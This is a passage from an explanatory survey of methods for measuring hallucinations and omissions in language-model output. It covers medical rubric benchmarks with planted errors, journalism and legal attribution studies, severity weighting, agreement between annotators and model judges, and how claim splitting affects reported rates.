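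Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of them were major. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the serious errors.

Counting omissions can also reverse a ranking. Over 25 notes, the prompt in Experiment 8 led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while Experiment 11 had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Experiment 8 ranks higher if only hallucinations count, but most doctors would probably prefer the notes from Experiment 11.

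Omissions are harder to define than false statements, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The reviewers had to decide which sentences in the transcript were clinically relevant, and a specialist might want details that a family doctor would skip. When doctors wrote notes from the transcripts, they hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

GPT-4 is now an old model, all the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from its product. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems.

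### Dangerous errors that leave a score unchanged

Many medical benchmarks score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". A model judge checks each criterion, and the answer earns or loses the points attached to it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores fall when an answer contains a serious medical error.

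The paper uses 13 types of error. Eight concern what the answer tells the patient: a wrong diagnosis, an unsupported additional diagnosis, a wrong treatment, a wrong dose, a wrong threshold (such as a blood pressure target), a drug that is unsafe for this patient, too little urgency (under-triage) and too much urgency (over-triage). Three concern how the answer presents evidence: fabricated evidence, overconfidence and overgeneralisation. The last two are omissions and failure to ask for necessary information. The paper defines hallucinations as convincing but factually incorrect responses, which doesn't obviously cover these last two types.

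The procedure for planting an error had five steps.

1. OpenAI's o3 answered a question from the benchmark.
2. Two other models independently decided which types of error could apply. A dosage error, for example, requires an answer that discusses medication.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite edited the answer to add one error, without seeing the rubric.
4. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits. A model judge checked that the error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read well. An edit that failed got one more attempt.
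5. The benchmark's own judge scored the original and the edited answer against the same rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers then examined a sample of 117 edited answers from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers read each pair of answers and said whether the change could alter the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one case, the edit replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children.

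The scores mostly stayed the same.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

Even 31.1% probably overstates how often the HealthBench rubrics caught the error. Adding a medical error should not raise a score, so many of the increases probably come from the judge marking the same content differently each time. That variation would also lower some scores. If it lowered about as many as it raised, the rubrics caught the error in only about 20% of pairs. When the researchers regraded a set of HealthBench answers with two other judges, the most common result was still an unchanged score.

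HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so there are fewer chances to check the fact that changed. The HealthBench results for different types of error suggest that what the criteria cover also matters. The second column gives the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer expected a change in care, based on only 18 reviews per type.

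| Planted error | Could change care | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Drug unsafe for this patient | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Omission | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
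| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

Every reviewer thought that the wrong doses and thresholds could change care, yet the rubrics seldom caught them. Farrow and colleagues explain that rubric writers can foresee some errors much better than others. Someone writing criteria for a question about chest pain will naturally include a recommendation to get help quickly, but can't list every drug an answer might mention and every wrong dose of each.

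The researchers tried two remedies. First, they added a criterion for each type of error to the rubrics. These criteria caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but the judge also frequently called real studies fabricated, especially recent ones that it had not seen in training. Second, they had a model split each answer into claims and check them through web search. On 380 pairs where the rubric had given equal scores, this found about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct.

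The pairs contain planted errors, and the paper doesn't estimate how often models make such errors on their own. It does show that a response can get a high rubric score and still contain a dangerous dose. Some developers also use rubric scores as a reward in training, which would give the model no signal that the dose was wrong.

### Attribution in journalism

Journalists need to know who said something as well as whether it is true. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools on a collection of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases, and supplied 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT could take only 100, so the study had 40 responses.

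Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained a hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents. This difference is suggestive at best, because 13% is only two responses out of 15 and the tools date from the summer of 2025. Although ChatGPT and Gemini had equal rates, faulty Gemini responses contained four hallucinations on average, compared with 1.5 for faulty ChatGPT responses.

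One author labelled every sentence using an existing set of categories for errors such as wrong numbers and wrong dates. Almost all the hallucinations fell under "miscellaneous". Hagar and colleagues found two patterns among them.

- **Unsupported descriptions of a source.** A tool stated that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was meant for lawyers, although nothing in the document indicated this.
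- **Lost attribution.** A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement that TikTok is dangerous.

An entailment test should catch the lost attribution, because "the senator said that TikTok is dangerous" does not entail "TikTok is dangerous". The usual label for this error would be "unsupported", or extrinsic. But an editor couldn't tell from that label whether the sentence needs only the senator's name or describes an invented event that has to be cut.

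The paper plays down invention and emphasises overconfident interpretation. But several of the hallucinations were fabricated quotations, which many editors would consider worse than a wrong guess about an article's audience.

### Correct answers with bad citations in law

Lawyers have a similar concern about sources. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 questions. They judged separately whether each answer was correct and whether the cited source supported it.

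| Answer | Citation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supports the answer | Accurate |
| Correct | Missing | Incomplete |
| Correct | Does not support the answer | Hallucination |
| Wrong | Any or none | Hallucination |
| Refusal | None needed | Incomplete |

The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, depending on the product, although their makers had advertised them as largely free of hallucinations. The products have changed since 2024, but separating the two judgments is still useful, and HalluHard applies a similar test to its legal and medical questions.

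A correct answer with a bad citation would pass a fact-check, but it is a serious error in law. Courts expect an authority for each proposition, and a lawyer who files the citation misstates what a real case decided. Magesh and colleagues also found that some tools confused a party's argument with the court's decision, an error similar to dropping the senator's name.

A wrong answer and a correct answer with an unsuitable citation have different consequences, so one combined hallucination rate loses information. A lawyer who reads the cited case may discover that it doesn't support the answer and find a better case. If the answer itself is wrong, the lawyer may have to abandon the whole argument.

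The fields would also rate the same error differently. In one test case, Farrow and colleagues planted a citation to an invented 2023 registry of hair transplants as the source for a correct survival figure. A physiotherapist thought the error would not change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might, because a patient could agree to surgery based on invented evidence. In a legal brief, an invented source for a correct statement would be a serious fault whatever the client did next.

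### Combining severity with frequency

A simple way to combine the two is to multiply the number of errors at each level of severity by a weight, and add up the results:

harm score = (minor errors × weight of a minor error) + (major errors × weight of a major error)

Suppose that two models each answer 1,000 medical questions, and that a major error counts ten times as much as a minor one.

| | Minor errors | Major errors | All errors | Harm score |
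|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 | 2 | 30 | 28 + 20 = 48 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 + 60 = 66 |

Model B makes fewer than half as many errors but does more harm. This result depends on how much more weight a major error gets than a minor one. If a major error counted only three times as much, Model A would score 34 and Model B 24. The scores are equal at a weight of 5.5, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the ranking if their weights are all well above 5.5 or all well below it.

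The same calculation applies to the two sets of clinical notes. Experiment 8 had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and Experiment 11 had two major hallucinations. Experiment 8 is better only if a major hallucination is more than ten times as bad as a major omission. That ratio is hard to defend, since either kind of error could change the patient's treatment.

When one system has lower rates of both hallucinations and omissions than another, it ranks higher however the two errors are weighted. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares a group of cooperating models with a single model on advice about strokes. The group had lower rates of both hallucinations (20.6% against 33.6%) and omissions (24.5% against 38.5%).

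In a weighted sum, enough trivial errors can outweigh a fatal one. If a lethal dose had 1,000 times the weight of a slightly wrong appointment time, a thousand such times would count as much as one lethal dose. A hospital could avoid this by setting a separate limit on major errors that applies however few minor errors there are.

Asgari and colleagues follow the practice for medical devices and use a grid instead of a sum. One axis divides the likelihood of an error into five bands, and the other divides the possible harm into five levels, from minor to catastrophic. The grid keeps rare but grave errors visible. However, the middle likelihood band runs from 10% to 60%, so an error could become five times as common without moving on the grid.

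The levels also change meaning when other researchers borrow them. In the original scheme, an error that could kill one patient is "major", and an error is "catastrophic" only if it could harm several patients. Kim, Jeong and colleagues adapted an earlier version of the scheme so that any error that could cause severe harm or death is "catastrophic". They define "major" as a high probability of harmful decisions, which brings likelihood into what should be a measure of harm. Counts of "major" errors from two papers may therefore cover different kinds of error.

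### Who should set the weights

In the study of clinical notes, two authors scored the harm the errors could do. Both worked for the company whose product the study helped to improve. They may have scored fairly, but a vendor has an interest in low scores. At a minimum, someone independent should set the weights before seeing the results.

Clinicians are the right people to predict what an error would lead to, but they have less authority to judge how bad that outcome is for the people affected. For example, most of Farrow and colleagues' reviewers thought that an unnecessary trip to the emergency department (over-triage) was unlikely to harm the patient. The patient may still lose a day's pay and have a frightening night, and a crowded hospital may have to delay treating someone who is really ill. A patient, a doctor and a hospital manager could agree on these effects and still disagree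 about how serious the error is.

Experts do not always agree on the effects either. The two reviewers in *When Rubrics Fail* gave the same answer for 69.2% of the pairs, but they said yes so often that random answers at the same overall rate would have matched about 68% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. Without these four types of error, agreement rose to 84%. The reviewers agreed on every pair involving wrong doses, wrong thresholds or under-triage, though there were only nine pairs of each.

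Kim, Jeong and colleagues found less agreement with a finer scale. Seven annotators with medical training labelled models' responses to 20 published hospital cases, choosing from 11 types of hallucination and six levels of risk. Their agreement was 0.272 for the type and 0.347 for the risk, on an index from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical labels. The researchers call this moderate, but it seems low for labels that are supposed to guide decisions about safety.

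One of their cases suggests why. A model asked to put the events of a patient's illness in order left out a gastric bypass that was crucial to the diagnosis. One annotator noticed the omission and labelled it "other unsupported", because the list of error types had none for missing information. Two others recorded only problems with the timeline. A category for omissions would have given the first annotator a proper label and might have prompted the others to look for the missing operation.

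These results favour a coarse scale of two or three levels. Clinicians can evidently recognise a dangerous dose, and such a scale captures most of what they know. Where they disagree, as on fabricated evidence, an evaluator can calculate the harm score twice, once with a low weight and once with a high one, and check whether the ranking changes.

### Relevance within a field and comparison between fields

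The more closely an evaluation fits one field, the harder it is to compare with others. Even within medicine, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Ye and colleagues conclude that error rates for medical questions, clinical notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports cannot be directly compared. For discharge summaries, they suggest that errors per document are a better measure than a rate per sentence, and cite a study that found an average of 2.91 errors in summaries written by a model and 1.82 in those written by doctors.

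Severity ratings don't solve this, because the fields define severity differently. In the study of journalism, 14% of the hallucinations were "alarming", meaning that the text was fundamentally distorted or completely fabricated. In the clinical notes, 44% were "major" because they could change a patient's care. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the journalism scale measures how far the text departs from the source, while the medical scale measures the possible consequences of the error.

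The loss is acceptable for a hospital choosing between two note-taking systems, because it only needs to compare them with each other. It is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is more reliable in general, or for a regulator who has to set one rule for several industries.

Evaluators can keep much of the comparability between fields by recording a basic label separately from field-specific details. They first give each claim a label that works in any field, such as true, false or unknown, judged against a stated reference. They then add the field's own error type, such as "wrong dose" or "lost attribution", and a severity level. Omissions need a separate list because there is no claim to label. A developer can compare the basic labels between fields if the references and methods are similar, and a hospital can use the full set.

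Assessing the harm an error can do costs more, since clinicians and lawyers have to do part of the labelling. Some evaluators skip it. Of 30 studies in a review that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites, only one analysed the harm that a model's errors could do to patients.

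## How annotators and model judges decide on a label

Even when an evaluator has written down the reference and the conflict policy, the instructions may leave gaps. Annotators and model judges fill these with their own assumptions, which readers of the published labels can't see. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much this matters.

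Researchers commonly test hallucination detectors on questions that come with short reference answers. A model answers the questions, and software labels each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers then measure how well a detector picks out the answers labeled "hallucination". Errors in the labels therefore make the detector's score inaccurate.

### Two criteria behind one label

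Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the reference answer, and *c* a claim in *a*. As before, *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* implies *c*. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria:

Reference faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if and only if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one *c*.

Under the factual correctness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is contradicted by the reference or is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

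A response meets the first criterion if it makes at least one claim that the reference answer doesn't support. It meets the second only if a claim contradicts the reference answer or gets a detail wrong, such as a name or a date.

One of the study's questions asks for J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, and the reference answer is *The Catcher in the Rye*. A model gave this title and correctly added that the novel came out in 1951. The table shows how the two criteria treat that answer and some invented variations.

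| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | No hallucination | No hallucination |
| *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951 | Hallucination | No hallucination |
| *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1961 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| *Franny and Zooey* | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure" | No hallucination | No hallucination |

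The criteria differ only on the second row, but many correct answers belong there because chatbots seldom give only a title. The strict criterion suits summaries but makes little sense for a trivia question, because the reference answer isn't meant to be a full account of the novel.

The second criterion isn't purely about truth either, because contradicting the reference answer is enough to make an answer a hallucination. If an answer key wrongly dated Google's founding to 2001, the answer "1998" would be a hallucination under both criteria. In the terms of Liu and colleagues' unified definition, the second criterion adds the real world to the reference, but its conflict policy gives the answer key priority over the real world.

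### Cohen's kappa

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the reference answer left open. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them.

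The two agreed on 271 of the 300, or 90.3%. A percentage like this can be misleading. If only 10% of the answers in a dataset are hallucinations, an annotator who never reports one will agree with a perfect annotator 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each assigned the label "hallucination" at random but at their actual rate. For the annotator who never reports a hallucination, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. For the two annotators in the study, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is (0.903 − 0.497) ÷ (1 − 0.497), or 0.81.

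Researchers often describe kappa values in words, which can make agreement sound better than it is. *HalluVerse25* (2025), a benchmark in three languages, calls anything from 0.80 up "perfect agreement", including the 0.805 that its Turkish annotators reached. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 and still disagreed on one answer in ten.

### Seven judges and two prompts

Seven model judges then labelled the same 900 answers. In the first prompt, the researchers defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and told the judges not to use outside knowledge. In the second, they explained that a detail can be missing from the reference answer without contradicting it, and that correct additions are not hallucinations.

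The human annotator accepted 499 answers and labelled 401 as hallucinations. In the table, kappa is a range because each of the three answering models has its own value. The last two columns show total errors across all three models, with the total for the first prompt before the arrow and the total for the second after it.

| Judge | Kappa, first prompt | Kappa, second prompt | False alarms (of 499) | Missed hallucinations (of 401) |
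|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

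With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had accepted. Its agreement with the annotator was hardly better than chance. With the second prompt, it was among the best judges on the same answers and reference answers. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with either prompt.

Valjakka and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each judge interprets an ambiguous criterion, but the first prompt seems fairly clear. GPT-5.4 apparently followed it, while Claude Opus 4.7 applied something closer to the everyday meaning of "hallucination". If so, an evaluator who wanted the strict criterion would be better off with GPT-5.4. The study can't confirm this, because nobody labelled the answers by hand under the strict criterion.

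Valjakka and colleagues also conclude that every automatic method agreed with the main annotator substantially less than the second annotator did. This seems to overstate the gap for the best judges. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on 12% to 14% of the answers, compared with just under 10% for the second annotator. The main annotator's labels also contain some errors, since the researchers used them without resolving the two annotators' disagreements.

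### Criterion, structure and added detail

The second prompt was longer than the first and included a decision tree, so the improvement might have come from clearer instructions rather than the change in criterion. To check this, the researchers wrote two more prompts, one with the strict criterion and a decision tree and one with the factual criterion and no tree. The table gives GPT-5-mini's kappa over all 900 answers.

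| Criterion in the prompt | Without a decision tree | With a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The criterion matters far more than the structure. The tree even lowered agreement under the strict criterion, plausibly because it made the judge apply that criterion more thoroughly. When the test repeated the two original prompts, the kappa of an unchanged prompt moved from 0.76 to 0.81 for one set of answers, so differences of a few hundredths between judges mean little.

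Another test measured how many false alarms came from added details. The researchers took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question. They discarded two bad cuts, which left 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the first prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones.

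Added details caused more than half of these false alarms, though some of the alarms may have been justified. One answer that both annotators accepted mentions "flesh-toning", a technique that ancient painters supposedly used on statues. If the technique is made up, both annotators missed the error and the judge was right to flag the answer.

Longer answers were generally harder to label. With the second prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The longest of these had only 128 tokens, which is short for a chatbot, so agreement on ordinary responses may well be lower.

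### Word overlap and entailment

Many researchers use cheaper methods than a model judge to label answers. One is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference answer + words in the model's answer)

Researchers typically count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3 or 0.5. The score is twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The correct answer "The River Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne" has nine words and shares one, so it scores 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20, and counts as a hallucination. Another reference answer is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues". The wrong answer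 "Greek and Roman statues were white" has six words and shares five, so it scores 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67, and does not count as a hallucination.

Lowering the threshold keeps the answer about Melbourne from being labelled a hallucination, but more wrong answers also go undetected. Valjakka and colleagues chose thresholds between 0.03 and 0.10 because these best matched the human labels. ROUGE-L then wrongly flagged only 63 answers but missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations.

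They also tested an entailment model, which estimated whether the reference answer implied the language model's answer. Its errors went the other way, with 468 false alarms and only 6 missed hallucinations. The strict criterion should produce this pattern when the reference is a single name or phrase, since the title of a novel doesn't imply when it came out. The entailment model may have judged entailment correctly, but that is different from judging whether an answer is factually correct.

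### Detectors that look good only with certain labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how such labels affect research on detectors. The researchers had two small models answer questions from three datasets and labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then scored the same detectors against each set of labels.

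The scores below are for Mistral-7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it uses | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | The model's internal activity | 0.925 | 0.678 |
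| EigenScore | The model's internal activity | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meanings of several answers differ | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy goes from last of these four to first. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Guessing would score 0.5, though, and perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing, so the problem is at least as serious as the 45.9% figure suggests. However, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the average scores of three detectors rose slightly when the judge supplied the labels.

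Janiak and colleagues attribute much of the problem to answer length. ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as hallucinations, so a detector that only responds to length will score well against its labels. Simple statistics about answer length matched or beat some of the sophisticated detectors.

To justify using the judge, they tested it and ROUGE-L on 200 answers that three people had labelled. Both caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were hallucinations, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't apply to ordinary answers. The study also counts refusals as hallucinations, which Valjakka and colleagues do not, so the two studies would report very different hallucination rates for a model that often says "I don't know".

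Other measures are also unreliable outside the setting they were built for. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of measure on four datasets, using answers from 37 models. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of dialogues, where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. It scored only 0.49 on dialogues from a different benchmark. GPT-4 as a judge had the best average, 0.74.

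Some of the measures labelled every response as a hallucination. They still looked accurate on two datasets because most responses in them were hallucinations, and Kulkarni and colleagues call this success a mirage. Kappa would have revealed the problem, since it is 0 for any measure that always gives the same label.

### When more context helps a judge

Extra context has had mixed effects on judges in other studies, and the type of extra text seems to matter. Showing the preceding exchange didn't reliably help the judges that Ren and colleagues tested. Seo and colleagues gave 12 models nine worked examples of how to check a statement against a document, and all but one improved. The best model, OpenAI's o1, went from 85.4 to 88.7 out of 100. Adding rules has helped less reliably. Valjakka and colleagues' third prompt added instructions for unusual cases to the second, without a consistent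 benefit, and *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* cites a study in which the best judges did better with no instructions or scoring criteria.

Judges also tend to disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones. Judges then applied the references less accurately, except when a new reference matched what they had learned. They could evidently follow a reference, but favored what they had learned when the two conflicted. GPT-4o showed the same tendency in *Task Matters* (2025), though that check covered only 50 examples.

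A judge that favors its own knowledge over the reference is a serious problem for evaluations in which the reference is supposed to differ from the real world. If a user wants a faithful summary of a text that dates Google's founding to 2001, such a judge may accept "1998" and reject "2001", even though the evaluator had ruled out settling the conflict in favor of real-world facts.

Judges can also disregard evidence that they have just listed. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. The right verdict was that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side in 27 cases, and in 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 out of 33. A judge that makes this error could list two search results that contradict each other and still report that the sources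 support the answer.

These results suggest that extra text helps when it answers a question the judge would otherwise have to guess at, such as whether true additions are allowed. It seems to help less when the judge has to set aside something it already believes.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous cases

Human labels can be wrong too. Annotators had marked each of the 1,749 statements in *Verifying the Verifiers* as supported or unsupported by a document. Seo and colleagues then looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in three steps.

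1. Four language models checked every statement. If at least one disagreed with the human label, the statement went to the next step.
2. Three model judges examined the dissenting model's reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. If all three approved, the statement went to people.
3. Two of the researchers decided whether the model's reasoning was right and whether anything about the case was debatable.

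People had to inspect only 344 statements. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous cases and 68 cases where the model was wrong. Judging by the published totals, most of the wrong labels marked a supported statement as unsupported. The researchers warn against applying these proportions to the original datasets, partly because an earlier filter had removed about 42% of the statements.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth, behind o1 and two other reasoning models. This is good evidence that label quality affects rankings, but the procedure may favour large language models. A label could change only if one of the four models disagreed with it, so any error that those models shared with the annotators stayed in the data. The researchers left the four out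 of the ranking, but this only reduces the problem, because other language models probably make similar errors.

The ambiguous cases were in the set because a strong model had disagreed with their labels, so strong models can be expected to score low on them. This also explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on these cases, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect instead that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

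Researchers often disagreed about whether a case was ambiguous. In the first round, the two who inspected each case gave matching answers only 52.4% of the time, and they had to review 171 cases again. Ding and colleagues, whose VeriGray benchmark has separate labels for unclear sentences, point out that the automatic part of the search can't distinguish an ambiguous case from a wrong label.

### Error or a different assumption

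One way to make that distinction is to show both annotators the same evidence and ask again. If one of them overlooked a sentence in the document, pointing it out should end the disagreement. But if the document has the figure 1000.3 and the statement has 1000, they may still disagree, and without a rule about rounding, neither label is a mistake. Seo and colleagues found that such numerical cases made up 10% of their ambiguous set. In another 38%, the document was incomplete or only hinted at the answer, for example by including only part of a person's name when the statement had the full name.

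The direction of the disagreements also helps distinguish carelessness from the use of a different rule. Careless errors should include both false alarms and missed hallucinations. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 raised 381 false alarms and missed 4 hallucinations, which looks much more like a different rule than like carelessness, and most of the false alarms disappeared when the rule changed. But a lopsided result can have other causes. With the second prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 hallucinations and raised 26 false alarms, probably because the model is too weak for the task.

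Discussion between annotators can hide a difference in assumptions, because the final label doesn't record who gave way. A model's explanations may have a similar effect. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that people who settled disputed labels were influenced by seeing a model's reasons and the passages it had marked. The model may have pointed out real oversights or merely been persuasive. The same doubt applies to Seo and colleagues' corrections, since the people who made them were evaluating a model's argument.

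Agreement usually falls as the labels become more detailed. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its exact type. These figures are probably too high, because the second group of annotators reviewed the first group's labels instead of labelling the answers independently. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares a model judge with human annotators on records of industrial tasks carried out by several agents. In 32 cases, the judge and the humans both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location. The paper says two qualified reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a claim is an invention or a bad inference.

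Annotators can agree very closely when the rules leave them little to decide. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators worked from verified answers, supporting evidence and a fixed protocol that counted a wrong answer expressing doubt as an error but not as a hallucination. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. This shows that they applied the protocol consistently, but someone who counts such answers as hallucinations would reject some of the labels they agreed on.

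### Checking the labels before using them

Evaluators can start by testing a judge on a few simple cases that the possible criteria would label differently, such as a correct answer with a true added detail. Failing this test rules a judge out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable. Valjakka and colleagues gave their seven judges six such cases along with the second prompt, and every judge got all six right. One of them, Llama-3-8B, still went on to miss 65% of the real hallucinations.

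Researchers should therefore also test the judge on a sample of the actual answers. Two people should label the sample separately, using the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure, before they discuss it or see a model's reasoning. Reporting kappa alone isn't enough, because a judge that raises false alarms and one that misses hallucinations can have the same kappa but would distort a benchmark in opposite directions.

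The judge can be compared against the agreement between the two people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) treats a judge as human-like if its agreement with the annotators is within one standard deviation of their agreement with each other. It calls judges above this range "super-consistent". These judges aren't necessarily better, because if the annotators had good reasons to disagree, the judge may just be giving the most common answer to questions that have more than one.

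When cases remain ambiguous, evaluators can keep a label for each assumption, as they can for questions with several readings. If the choice of assumption changes how the models rank, readers need to know which assumption produced the published ranking. Evaluators have to repeat the whole check when the provider updates the judge or when the answers become much longer.

The sample can't be very small. With 300 answers labelled by two people, the 95% confidence interval for Valjakka and colleagues' human kappa was 0.73 to 0.88, so they couldn't confidently say that a judge with a kappa of 0.76 was worse than a second person. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for each of their difficult cases. At that rate, labelling 300 answers would take two people about 20 hours each.

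## How labels become a hallucination rate

Two evaluators with identical labels can publish very different hallucination rates. They may split responses into units of different sizes, combine the labels within a long response by different rules, or use different denominators.

### What a split can remove

Splitting a response into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence contains one claim for each state, but an evaluator could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Claims like the last one are nearly always true, so finer splitting will usually lower the hallucination rate per claim.

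Splitting can also change what a sentence means, as in these invented examples.

| What the split removes | Sentence in the response | Extracted claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun behind a pronoun | It sold shares to the public in 2004 (after a sentence about Google) | It sold shares to the public in 2004 | Nobody can check the claim |
| A date | In early 2023, British parties had to declare donations above £7,500 | British parties have to declare donations above £7,500 | A true statement becomes false |
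| A condition | If you have no penicillin allergy, you can take amoxicillin | You can take amoxicillin | Sound advice becomes dangerous for some patients |
| A hedge | Google may have begun in 1997 | Google began in 1997 | A guess becomes a false statement |

The extractor makes these mistakes, but the evaluator will count them against the model.

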